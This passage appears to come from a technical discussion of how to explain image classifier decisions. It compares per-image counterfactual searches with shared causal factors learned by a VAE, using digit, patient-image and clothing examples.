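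A separate search can start from any image that its generative model handles well, including one whose label depends on something rare, such as the grey dot. Shared factors are likely to miss the dot because it contributes little to the average. But a search usually returns only one explanation, and a decision can have several. For example, an 8 with two closed loops becomes a 3 if either loop opens. If the upper loop is only just closed, the nearest counterfactual opens it, and the user doesn't learn that the lower loop was equally necessary. Sweeping both factors from the same digit would show that the label depends on both loops.

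A search generally explains a single decision more faithfully than learned factors do, because it can work on the actual image and check the classifier's label for the result. Learned factors rely on the VAE's reconstruction, which may have lost the detail that decided the label. The advantage shrinks when the search uses a class-dependent flow or suppresses changes that look adversarial, because the result then depends more on which images are typical under the generative model.

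Separate searches don't describe different images in the same terms. If the classifier labels two patients "diseased", each patient's search produces a pair of pictures, and someone has to judge whether the same thing changed in both pairs. With shared factors, a developer can compare the two patients' codes directly and count how many other images have similar values. The comparison is only as good as the factors, and if there are several causal factors, their axes may still be arbitrary.

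A developer could also combine the designs, using each real image's causal factors to predict the classifier's label. An image would need a separate search only if the prediction was wrong or if varying the factors across their ranges, singly and together, didn't change the label. In the clothing experiment, the causal factors left at most about 5% of the labels on generated images unexplained. If the result were similar for real images, few of them would need a search.
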